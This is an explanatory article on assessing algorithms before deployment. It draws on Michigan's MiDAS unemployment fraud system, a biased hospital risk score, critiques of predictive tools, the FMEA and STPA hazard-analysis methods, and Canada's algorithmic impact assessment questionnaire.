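# Assessing the safety of algorithms before deployment

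## What a safety assessment before deployment is

A pre-deployment safety assessment checks whether an algorithm is safe enough for a particular use before an organisation puts it to that use. The organisation or a body with authority over it carries out the assessment. The algorithm might be a formula that scores loan applicants, software that reads X-rays, or an AI model that will attempt nearly any request. The assessment can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, and it is only a formality if refusal is not a real possibility.

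Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that should have failed a safety assessment before deployment. Claimants sued, so the public record of what went wrong is unusually detailed.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that it cost about $44 million and that the agency soon called it a success, on time and under budget. The agency used MiDAS partly to detect benefit fraud. It later acknowledged that in most cases between 2013 and 2015 this process ran from start to finish without human review, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

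The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, from a lawsuit that five claimants brought against agency staff and contractors, describes how MiDAS worked. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. It found intentional fraud if the claimant didn't respond or if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they wrote that the mistake was innocent. The program followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied, which could not establish whether anybody had meant to deceive. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the claimant faced a demand for the money plus a penalty of up to four times the sum, then seizure of tax refunds, then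 deductions from wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire went to Cahoo's online account almost a year later and got no answer. The eventual bill was $34,475, of which $7,095 was benefits and the rest penalty. (Cahoo admitted to deleting the agency's emails, having no further business with it. Plenty of people would.)

The arithmetic was also flawed. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but eligibility depends on what a person earned in a given week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. The averaged wages come to $400 a week, so the claimant appears to have worked in all nine weeks of unemployment.

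Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the MiDAS fraud findings examined so far were wrong. That early figure covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. Reviewers examined 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. They reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the other 22,589, in which the computer had opened the case and passed it to an investigator.

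The agency wrote that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Part-way through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traced 72% of the reversals among staff-handled cases to the averaging of wages. The agency reversed those findings by default unless the employer produced weekly figures. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of findings that the agency could not support when it reviewed its own work, which is still a serious failing in a procedure used to take people's wages.

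An ordinary check would have exposed the problem before launch. The agency could have run the logic trees on a batch of old claims without sending any letters, then asked people who knew the law to decide the flagged claims by hand. A small batch would have been enough. If 85% of findings are bad and a reviewer draws 20 at random, the chance that half or more hold up is about 1 in 4,000. The reviewers would have had to work from the law and weekly wages rather than the logic trees. Agency staff who made fraud findings used the same trees as the computer, which may be why so many of the findings with an investigator's name on them did not hold up either.

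Some of the people involved had doubts. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. The same firm also recommended the averaging and wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees, advice that "went unheeded" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*). As a defendant, Geskey had good reason to say this, and the judge could not tell which director had received the advice. Still, Michigan seems to have had misgivings about the system, but no one whose job was to collect the evidence and who could delay the launch because of it.

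### The terms, and three questions that come apart

An *algorithm* here is any computed procedure, from a scoring rule to an AI model, whose output shapes a decision or an action. It can be simple. The judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". A *system* is the algorithm together with the people, data, rules and institutions through which it acts. In Michigan, the system included the logic trees, the quarterly wage reports, the online mailbox, the penalty schedule and the collections staff. *Deployment* is the point at which the output can first affect people outside a test.

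*Harm* is damage to people's health, money, liberty or standing. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, a questionnaire sitting in a mailbox that its owner has stopped opening is a hazard, and the money missing from their pay some months later is the harm. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Distinguishing hazards from harms is useful because an assessor can find hazards before launch, when no harm has occurred yet.

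People often confuse whether an algorithm is safe in use with two separate questions: whether it works as its makers specified and whether it does what is needed.

MiDAS met its specification fairly well. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who directed the agency from 2014, testified that apart from hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do". But it had at least one malfunction. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records the Detroit Free Press obtained pointed to a fault in importing data, so accusations often went out without all the required information. A test against the specification could have caught that fault, but the logic trees would have passed, because the contractor coded the rules the agency supplied.

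The agency needed to tell fraud from error, and the program could not do this because it had no way of judging intent, however faithfully the contractor coded it. Safety depends on the whole system. A highly accurate fraud detector could still ruin people if its notices went to old addresses and penalties were applied automatically, while a mediocre one might do little damage if a flag led only to a polite phone call from someone looking at the person's file.

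### Why check beforehand

Agencies made wrongful fraud findings long before they had software, but a bad rule in code repeats the same error in every file that fits it, rather than in the one file an examiner misjudges. Charette reports that after MiDAS launched, the number of people under suspicion grew to about five times the old average, and the agency's revenue from fraud cases rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency could easily have read those increases as proof that the new system worked.

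Errors were harder to correct because MiDAS decided cases faster than judges could hear appeals. It usually issued its findings at night, and in one plaintiff's file a case went from pending to closed within seconds. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and the agency did not switch off automatic fraud decisions until that August.

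The harm was also difficult to put right. The agency set out to refund $20.8 million in 2017, but refunds could not undo all of the damage. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, repossessed cars, bankruptcies, and people who were still failing credit checks years afterwards. A court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants in January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off. The lawsuit against individual officials achieved less. In 2023 appeal judges held two supervisors immune (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, FindLaw). The four remaining plaintiffs had lost no ongoing benefit payments and had received some notice before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such treatment was unlawful. The computer system remained in use after most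 of the litigation had ended. *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023) announced a replacement, and *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reported that it went live in November 2026.

Testing a tool before deployment delays whatever good it would do, and Michigan's officials had reasons to automate. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, Carr notes, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. But the testing in question was only a few days' work with old files, so it was clearly worth the delay. The decision can be harder for a tool that might save lives.

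No assessment will foresee every use. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* gives the example of a device for finding lost belongings, which stalkers hid on people to track them. An imaginative assessor might have predicted that use, but there will be others that nobody predicts. Conditions will also change after the test. An approval therefore covers a stated use under stated conditions, and someone has to keep monitoring the algorithm after launch.

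### Where the idea comes from

The usual model is drug approval. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed about a hundred people in the United States, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. From 1962 they also had to show that it worked. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA also vets some medical software under the law on devices. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a similar federal agency for other software, which would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective.

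The comparison with drug trials is useful but can mislead, because a pill is the same in every hospital, while the harm an algorithm does depends partly on how an office uses it. Michigan's logic trees would have done much less damage in an office where an examiner phoned the claimant before deciding anything, so a trial of the code alone would have missed much of the danger.

A different model came from environmental law. US federal agencies must study how a proposed project would affect its surroundings. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed that public agencies do the same for automated decisions by studying the likely effects, publishing the results and hearing objections before signing a contract. The paper acknowledged that environmental statements had "by no means solved" environmental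 damage, though the process was reputed to have made agencies more attentive to it. The two models differ over who can stop a project. A drug regulator is separate from the company and can refuse approval. An impact assessment mostly leaves the decision with the agency that wants the tool, and relies on publicity and the agency's critics to make a bad decision uncomfortable.

The White House's *Blueprint*, which had no legal force, borrowed from both traditions. It called for public consultation, and for testing in conditions as close as possible to real use and comparing the results with the performance of the existing procedure, which is often human. It also stated explicitly that the possible outcomes should include not deploying the system.

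From about 2023, the same demand was made of general-purpose AI models, which can do so many tasks that nobody can list their uses in advance. Britain set up a government institute that year to test the most advanced ones, before release where possible. Neither older approach fits these models well. An assessor can start from the disease a drug is meant to treat or the river a dam is built on, but the purpose of a general-purpose model is much harder to write down.

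### An example to work with

A hypothetical agency illustrates the steps. It handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. The agency wants a tool that flags suspect claims, but it has not yet bought one or decided what should happen to claimants whose claims are flagged. On both counts, it is in a better position than Michigan was by October 2013.

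For this agency an assessment would go in the following order, and a bad enough answer at any step can end it.

1. Define the use. Write down what the tool is for, which claims it covers, who acts on a flag and what that means for the claimant. Then ask whether any algorithm could do the job.
2. List the harms. Work out how the system could hurt people, and set a limit for each harm before anyone has seen a test result.
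3. Test. Measure the tool's errors on claims that its builders did not use, then try it with real caseworkers while mistakes are still cheap to reverse.
4. Build the argument. Set out in writing why the evidence shows that the tool is safe enough for the stated use, and include the evidence that points the other way.
5. Decide. Someone with the power to refuse reads the argument and approves the tool, approves it with conditions, or turns it down.

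## Defining what the algorithm is for and whether it can do it

An assessment starts with a written *intended-use* statement of about a page. It should specify the decision the algorithm is used for, the people affected, the user, the consequence of each possible output (including no flag) and the *comparator*, meaning what would happen without the algorithm. "To support the prevention of benefit fraud" is too vague to assess, because it could describe a tool that sorts an inbox or one that cuts off people's income.

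The benefits agency has yet to decide what a flag should lead to. It could adopt either of these statements.

| | Prompt for a caseworker | Automatic stop on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which claims a caseworker looks into first | Whether the agency goes on paying a claim |
| People affected | Everyone behind the 100,000 claims a year | Everyone behind the 100,000 claims a year |
| User | A trained caseworker with time to read the file | Nobody; the payment software acts on the flag |
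| If the tool flags a claim | The caseworker reads the file and phones the claimant; payments continue unless the caseworker finds evidence of fraud | Payments stop that day; the claimant gets a letter and must show that the claim is honest |
| If it does not | The claim gets the same checks as now | The agency pays without further checks |
| Comparator | Caseworkers choose which claims to look into | A caseworker gathers evidence and hears the claimant before stopping a payment |

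The same code could run under either statement of purpose. Any realistic tool will flag some honest claims. An honest claimant who is wrongly flagged gets an awkward phone call if the flag is only a prompt, but may be unable to pay the rent if it stops payments. The agency therefore has to choose between these uses before it sets limits or runs tests, because an error rate that is tolerable for a prompt may be far too high for stopping payments.

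Sometimes writing down what an algorithm is meant to do is enough to expose a fault. A frank statement for MiDAS would have included a line such as "the agency treats an unanswered questionnaire as fraud", and someone would have had to sign it.

The group of people an algorithm will be used on can determine both what it is useful for and whether its test results apply. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an expensive scan. They cannot see the disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), which is 20 times cheaper and 10 times more common, but there are signs that AI models can. Developers can check such a model only on patients who had both tests, and those patients' doctors had a reason to order the scan. If a hospital runs the model on that same group, it may save some unnecessary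 scans. If it runs the model on everyone with an ECG, it may catch disease that doctors missed, but the disease is presumably rarer in that group, so a larger share of the alarms will be false and the earlier test results no longer apply.

An assessor should choose what to compare the tool with just as carefully. One comparison is with what the office would do without a model, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls the "bureaucratic counterfactual". This is usually some mixture of rules, priority categories and staff discretion, and it is rarely neutral. One study the paper describes found that priority lists for housing vouchers combined ideas about who deserves help with local ties and health needs, and that nobody had tied the lists to any particular result. The assessor should also compare the tool with the best cheap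 alternative, which may be a checklist. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) notes that formulas a person can work out by hand match machine learning on a range of tasks.

### What the agency wants and what its files record

The agency may write a clear statement and still want something that its data cannot provide. *Validity* is the degree to which a test or score measures what its makers say it measures. Social scientists have long argued over the validity of their measures, and Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, turn their concepts into questions for a team deciding whether to build a predictive tool at all. (Benchmarks for general-purpose AI models have validity problems of their own.)

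The agency wants to find people who lie to get money, but its files record only whom it caught or thought it had caught. Researchers call what the agency wants to find the *construct* and the record used in its place the *target*. Suppose Michigan had trained a model on the findings that MiDAS made alone and the agency later reviewed. A model that reproduced those findings perfectly would score 100% against the records, even though the review overturned 85% of them.

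Substitutions like this are common, and Wang and colleagues list several. A tool meant to detect child maltreatment predicts whether a child will enter foster care or attract several referrals within two years. A tool meant to assess a defendant's dangerousness for courts predicts re-arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. Facebook's suicide-risk tool predicts whether someone judged a user to be at high risk. All three use an earlier decision by an official or reviewer as a substitute for the fact they are meant to assess.

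### Health cost in place of health need

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find candidates. The industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers seldom get.

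The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital treated this predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

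The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score was a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, and blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so any accurate forecast of spending would understate how sick they were. The paper attributes the lower spending to obstacles such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

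To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured illness by counting chronic conditions, which is also a stand-in for need. A count gives mild and severe illnesses the same weight and misses undiagnosed ones, but it is much closer than medical spending to what the programme was meant to address.

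The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table gives results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
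| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked highest, even though all three models predicted reasonably well. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

Doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias against Black patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score level. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised their share to 29.2%. This is a reason to doubt that a caseworker would catch whatever a fraud tool gets wrong.

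The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores, an excess of 48,772. When the two teams switched to a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, so it does not show that any hospital went on to use a better score. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* (2019) names the seller as Optum and reports that it was working with the researchers on a correction. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, according to a 2019 news item in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

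Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that manufacturers should do "a basic set of audits" before a product reaches a patient. Whether such an audit is useful depends on what it compares the algorithm's predictions with. The algorithm described in the article would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with costs.

Later work on the same problem shows that the choice of inputs also matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They kept cost as the target and compared a model with 150 inputs to one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases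 the next year, and more Black patients.

More information made the model worse because it helped the model predict fraud findings rather than fraud itself. Two benefit claimants might each have one past fraud finding, but one lives where inspectors call often and the other where they rarely do. If location has little to do with honesty, the claimant in the heavily inspected area has probably cheated less, because it takes fewer offences to get caught there. But a model that predicts fraud findings will rate that claimant the higher risk.

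Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the target, Z the doubtful input and X the other inputs. If the model is linear in Z and gives it nonzero weight, then leaving Z out reduces the mean squared error on Y whenever the average of Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero or has the opposite sign to the average of Cov(Y′, Z | X). In other words, leaving out an input reduces error if, among otherwise similar people, the input rises with the target but falls with the true outcome or is unrelated to it. An agency seldom observes Y, so it has to argue for the sign of the first covariance from what it knows about how its records were produced. It can also pay to measure Y for a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method that identified cost as the biased target from 1,024 patient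 records, so the sample need not be enormous.

### The case against predicting what people will do

Wang and colleagues think problems like these are normal in what they call predictive optimization, which is using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Mismatched targets are one of seven flaws they describe. Their examples include a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm, although fraud tools are a borderline case because they judge a claim already made.

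Several of the others concern accuracy. A risk tool for American courts drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its cut-offs lead to too many detentions. Some outcomes are also hard to predict. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants, had 137 pieces of information available but did about as well as a formula that used two, and no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will produce false alarms at different rates.

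The remaining objections concern how the score is used and how people respond to it. People need an explanation and a workable appeal, and providing them uses up the savings that were the reason for adopting the tool. People also change their behavior in response to a score. One proposal for allocating donor kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. Finally, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

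The team reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible applications and picked eight consequential ones. They reported at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in every tool, and concluded that such tools should count as illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. These findings are weaker than they sound, because partial evidence includes inference from similar products and the eight tools are not a random sample. The results are a good reason to check for all seven flaws, but an assessor cannot use them to estimate how often a flaw is serious enough to rule out a tool.

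*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Raji, Kumar and colleagues, argues that many deployed AI products do not work, and that critics as well as sellers tend to assume they do. The paper sorts the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment and misleading claims about what a product can do. An assessor should look first for impossible tasks, such as working out from a wage record whether somebody meant to deceive, because no amount of engineering will fix them.

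The usual reply is that people are no better. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and biased. In 2006 Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research comparing mental-health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones and found the statistical ones somewhat more accurate. A 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database describes tests in which machine-learning systems were biased, but less so than people.

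This reply is strong when somebody has tested people and the tool on the same cases, against a sound target. The heart-disease model could qualify, because the scan gives a reliable answer and doctors cannot detect the disease from an ECG at all. Rejecting a good tool there would leave patients with something worse. But the reply is weak when the target is a record of earlier human decisions, such as arrests. A tool that predicts arrests better than judges do may not be better at judging who is dangerous.

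It also leaves out other remedies. Wang and colleagues suggest helping defendants get to court instead of predicting who will fail to appear, and drawing lots among qualified applicants where nobody can forecast success. The critics have the stronger argument when such an option exists, and when the decision imposes a burden that the person cannot avoid by going elsewhere. For example, someone claiming benefits cannot apply to a different agency. The agency also cannot say its tool is better than its caseworkers if it has never checked how often the caseworkers are wrong.

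### Why an accurate prediction may not help

Wang and colleagues report finding no real problem in which a forecast alone was enough to choose the best action. For example, a college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring might keep the first student enrolled but would not help the second stay. Some economists have argued, however, that many policy problems need only a forecast, as does deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella does not change the chance of rain, and its effect is already known.

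These tools have had mixed results in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. They also cite an observational study suggesting that Wisconsin's system for warning schools about likely dropouts had little or no benefit. In another study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers mostly ignored it, so even accurate recommendations would have had little effect.

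Joshi and colleagues advise developers to start from the outcome they want and work backwards. If the benefits agency did this, it might find that its goal is to lose less money without hurting honest people, and that catching fraud is only one way to do that. A clearer form might have prevented some of Michigan's innocent overpayments. Only a trial that measures outcomes can show whether a tool helps, but an assessor can ask at this stage which action is supposed to help.

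Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die whatever doctors do, and the doctors withhold treatment that would have saved 40 of them. All 100 die, so the model looks correct every time in the hospital's records. Outside medicine the effect is usually weaker. Wang and colleagues note that setting higher bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend can make reoffending more likely, and that charging a risky borrower more for a loan makes repayment harder.

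The automatic stop on payments would have this effect at the benefits agency. If the tool flags 100 honest claimants and the agency stops their money, 60 might miss the deadline to reply because they have moved, never saw the letter, or could not face it. If the agency records silence as fraud, as Michigan did, its files will list 60 honest people as confirmed frauds. The tool will look accurate to a manager who checks it against those files, and the next version will be trained on the same errors.

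Acting on a danger can also hide it in the data. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. These patients did better because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care. If staff had treated them less urgently because of the prediction, they would have withdrawn the care that produced the good result.

The agency can avoid this problem by judging the tool against something its output cannot influence. It can run the tool on live claims without acting on the flags, or have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims without seeing the flags. Both are much easier before deployment, when the tool has not yet affected the records.

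### Findings that should end the assessment

Any one of these is reason enough to stop before paying for tests:

- The people in charge cannot agree on an intended-use statement, or will not write down what happens to someone whom the tool flags.
- Nothing in the data bears on the thing they want to know.
- The target is a record of earlier decisions, and nobody can check even a sample of those decisions against the facts.
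- Nobody can name an action that would follow from the output and do some good, or the office has no staff to carry it out.
- The tool's own consequences would generate the evidence for judging it, and the agency refuses to hold any cases back.
- A checklist or a plain rule already does the job about as well.

A refusal at this point applies only to the stated use, so the agency can change the use and start again. The automatic stop should not proceed in its present form, because the agency's data cannot establish intent and cutting off payments would create what looks like proof of guilt. The prompt can proceed only if the agency first has experienced staff decide a batch of old claims by hand, from the law and the full file, so that the tool's builders and testers have better evidence than past accusations.

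## Listing possible harms and setting limits for each

The benefits agency now has to work out how using its tool as a prompt for caseworkers could hurt someone. A group working without a method tends to list the failures its members have already seen, so engineers in dangerous industries use methods for examining a system in a fixed order. One common method is to examine the system's parts in turn, and a newer one is to examine the instructions that people and machines give each other.

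### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a five-step method that dates from the American military of the late 1940s. Carmakers and hospitals now use it too.

1. List the parts of the system and what each should do. The agency's list would include the import of wage records, the score, the caseworker's screen and the phone call.
2. Write down the ways each part could fail.
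3. Trace the effect of each failure on the rest of the system and on people.
4. Note the likely cause, and any existing check that would catch it.
5. Rate the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, fix the worst failures and rate them again.

Suppose an employer reports wages without a weekly breakdown. The software spreads the total evenly across the weeks, as Michigan's did, so an honest claimant appears to have worked while claiming benefits. The agency might rate the severity of this error at 4, because a flag leads only to a phone call, and its likelihood at 8. It might rate the difficulty of detection at 7, because an averaged wage looks normal on a screen. Multiplying the three ratings gives 224. One fix is to stop the tool from scoring any claim without weekly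 wages.

The multiplication is the weakest part of the method. The ratings are ranks, and a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, so it is hard to say what the product means. A rare fault that cuts off someone's income could score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, the same as a spelling mistake in nearly every letter (2 × 9 × 3). The American and German car industries dropped this score from their joint manual in 2019 and replaced it with a table that gives severity the most weight.

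FMEA also misses hazards that arise when every part works as intended, as Michigan's logic trees did.

### Going through the instructions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to deal with accidents in which nothing had broken. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A person or machine gives instructions and gets information back, and accidents happen when an instruction is wrong for the circumstances. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

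1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the agency, one loss is that an honest claimant cannot pay the rent. The hazard is that payments stop when nobody has found evidence of fraud.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. Managers set targets for caseworkers, caseworkers instruct the payment software, and claimants reply or appeal.
3. Take each instruction and ask how it could be unsafe.
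4. Work out why anyone would give the unsafe instruction, and change the design to prevent it.

The third step uses four standard prompts. The table applies them to the instruction "stop payments".

| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A caseworker confirms a fraud but payments continue |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | A caseworker stops an honest claimant's payments because of a flag |
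| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Payments stop before the claimant has had a chance to reply |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The claimant proves the claim is honest but waits six weeks for payments to resume |

The fourth step might reveal that the caseworker's screen shows "no reply" but not whether the claimant ever opened the message. Patti Jo Cahoo's unanswered questionnaire in Michigan is an example of this hazard. The agency could change the screen to show whether a message has reached the claimant, and forbid staff to treat a missing reply as evidence.

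STPA produces a long list with no likelihoods, so it gives little help in deciding what to fix first. It also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. An analyst could easily leave out someone who is too frightened of an investigation to claim at all, because that person receives no instruction from anybody.

Researchers have tried both methods on machine learning. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to American prescription-monitoring programmes, several of which use a machine-learned risk score, to identify social and ethical risks and design controls against them. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to text-to-image models. It found technical and social hazards by examining the image model and how data preparation, models, users and development teams affected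 one another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an advanced AI model and identified causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss.

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about the two methods. The interviews suggested that the methods could give risk assessment a useful structure but would be hard to fit into fast-moving development. These case studies and first reactions show that the methods can find hazards in machine learning, but the researchers did not follow products into use to see whether fewer people were hurt.

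The agency could reasonably use FMEA for its data and software and STPA for anything that can affect a payment.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's version of the algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that ordinary staff can complete, which is useful because few government offices employ a safety engineer. The federal government requires it for tools that make or help to make administrative decisions about people. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such tools to include simple rules as well as neural networks. Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the final result.

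The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 of those points and impact on people for 52. The rest are for the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover *mitigation*, meaning steps the department has taken to reduce the risks.

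If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which in practice means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The risk score after any deduction, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level, which in turn determines the department's duties. The table shows the main duties in the 2023 version of the directive.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Human decision | Approval |
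|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Not required | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Not required | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

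From Level II up, departments also had to tell people that they were using the tool, explain any refusal of a benefit and study the effects on different groups. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of those amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the same pattern for expert review and human decisions but proposed public notice and a senior official's approval at every level.

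Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) gives the scores for a decision tree that Canada's immigration department built to check whether international students qualify to extend their study permits. The tool confirms eligibility for routine applications and sends the rest to an officer. It cannot refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application.

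The tool scored 58 for risk and 69 for mitigation. On the current scale, 69 is 90% of the maximum mitigation score of 77, so the department deducts 15% from the risk score. This lowers the risk score to 49.3, which is 29% of the maximum of 169 and puts the tool in Level II. Without the deduction it would be at 34%, which is also Level II.

The ban on refusals removes the worst hazard, but honest applicants from some groups could still wait longer if the tool cleared them less often than others. Applicants whom the tool does not clear have to wait for an officer, and extensions took 162 days on average. The department has said it will compare error rates between groups after launch.

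### Weaknesses of the questionnaire

Adding up points lets low scores in some areas hide a severe harm in another. A tool with the maximum score for impact and zero elsewhere would get 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is Level II. Maximum scores for the project and the type of decision as well would raise the total to 49%, still in Level II, where the 2023 rules did not require a person to make the final decision. No real tool would have such uneven scores, but an assessor should read the answers on impact before looking at the total.

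According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Treasury Board staff set the weights by judging how important each question is relative to the others, and have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team responsible for the questionnaire calls it a work in progress. Comparing raw scores across versions can be misleading. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment-insurance tool put it in Level I with a raw score of 30, while another set of Government of Canada results put a similar tool in Level II with a score of 27, probably because the maximum score had changed.

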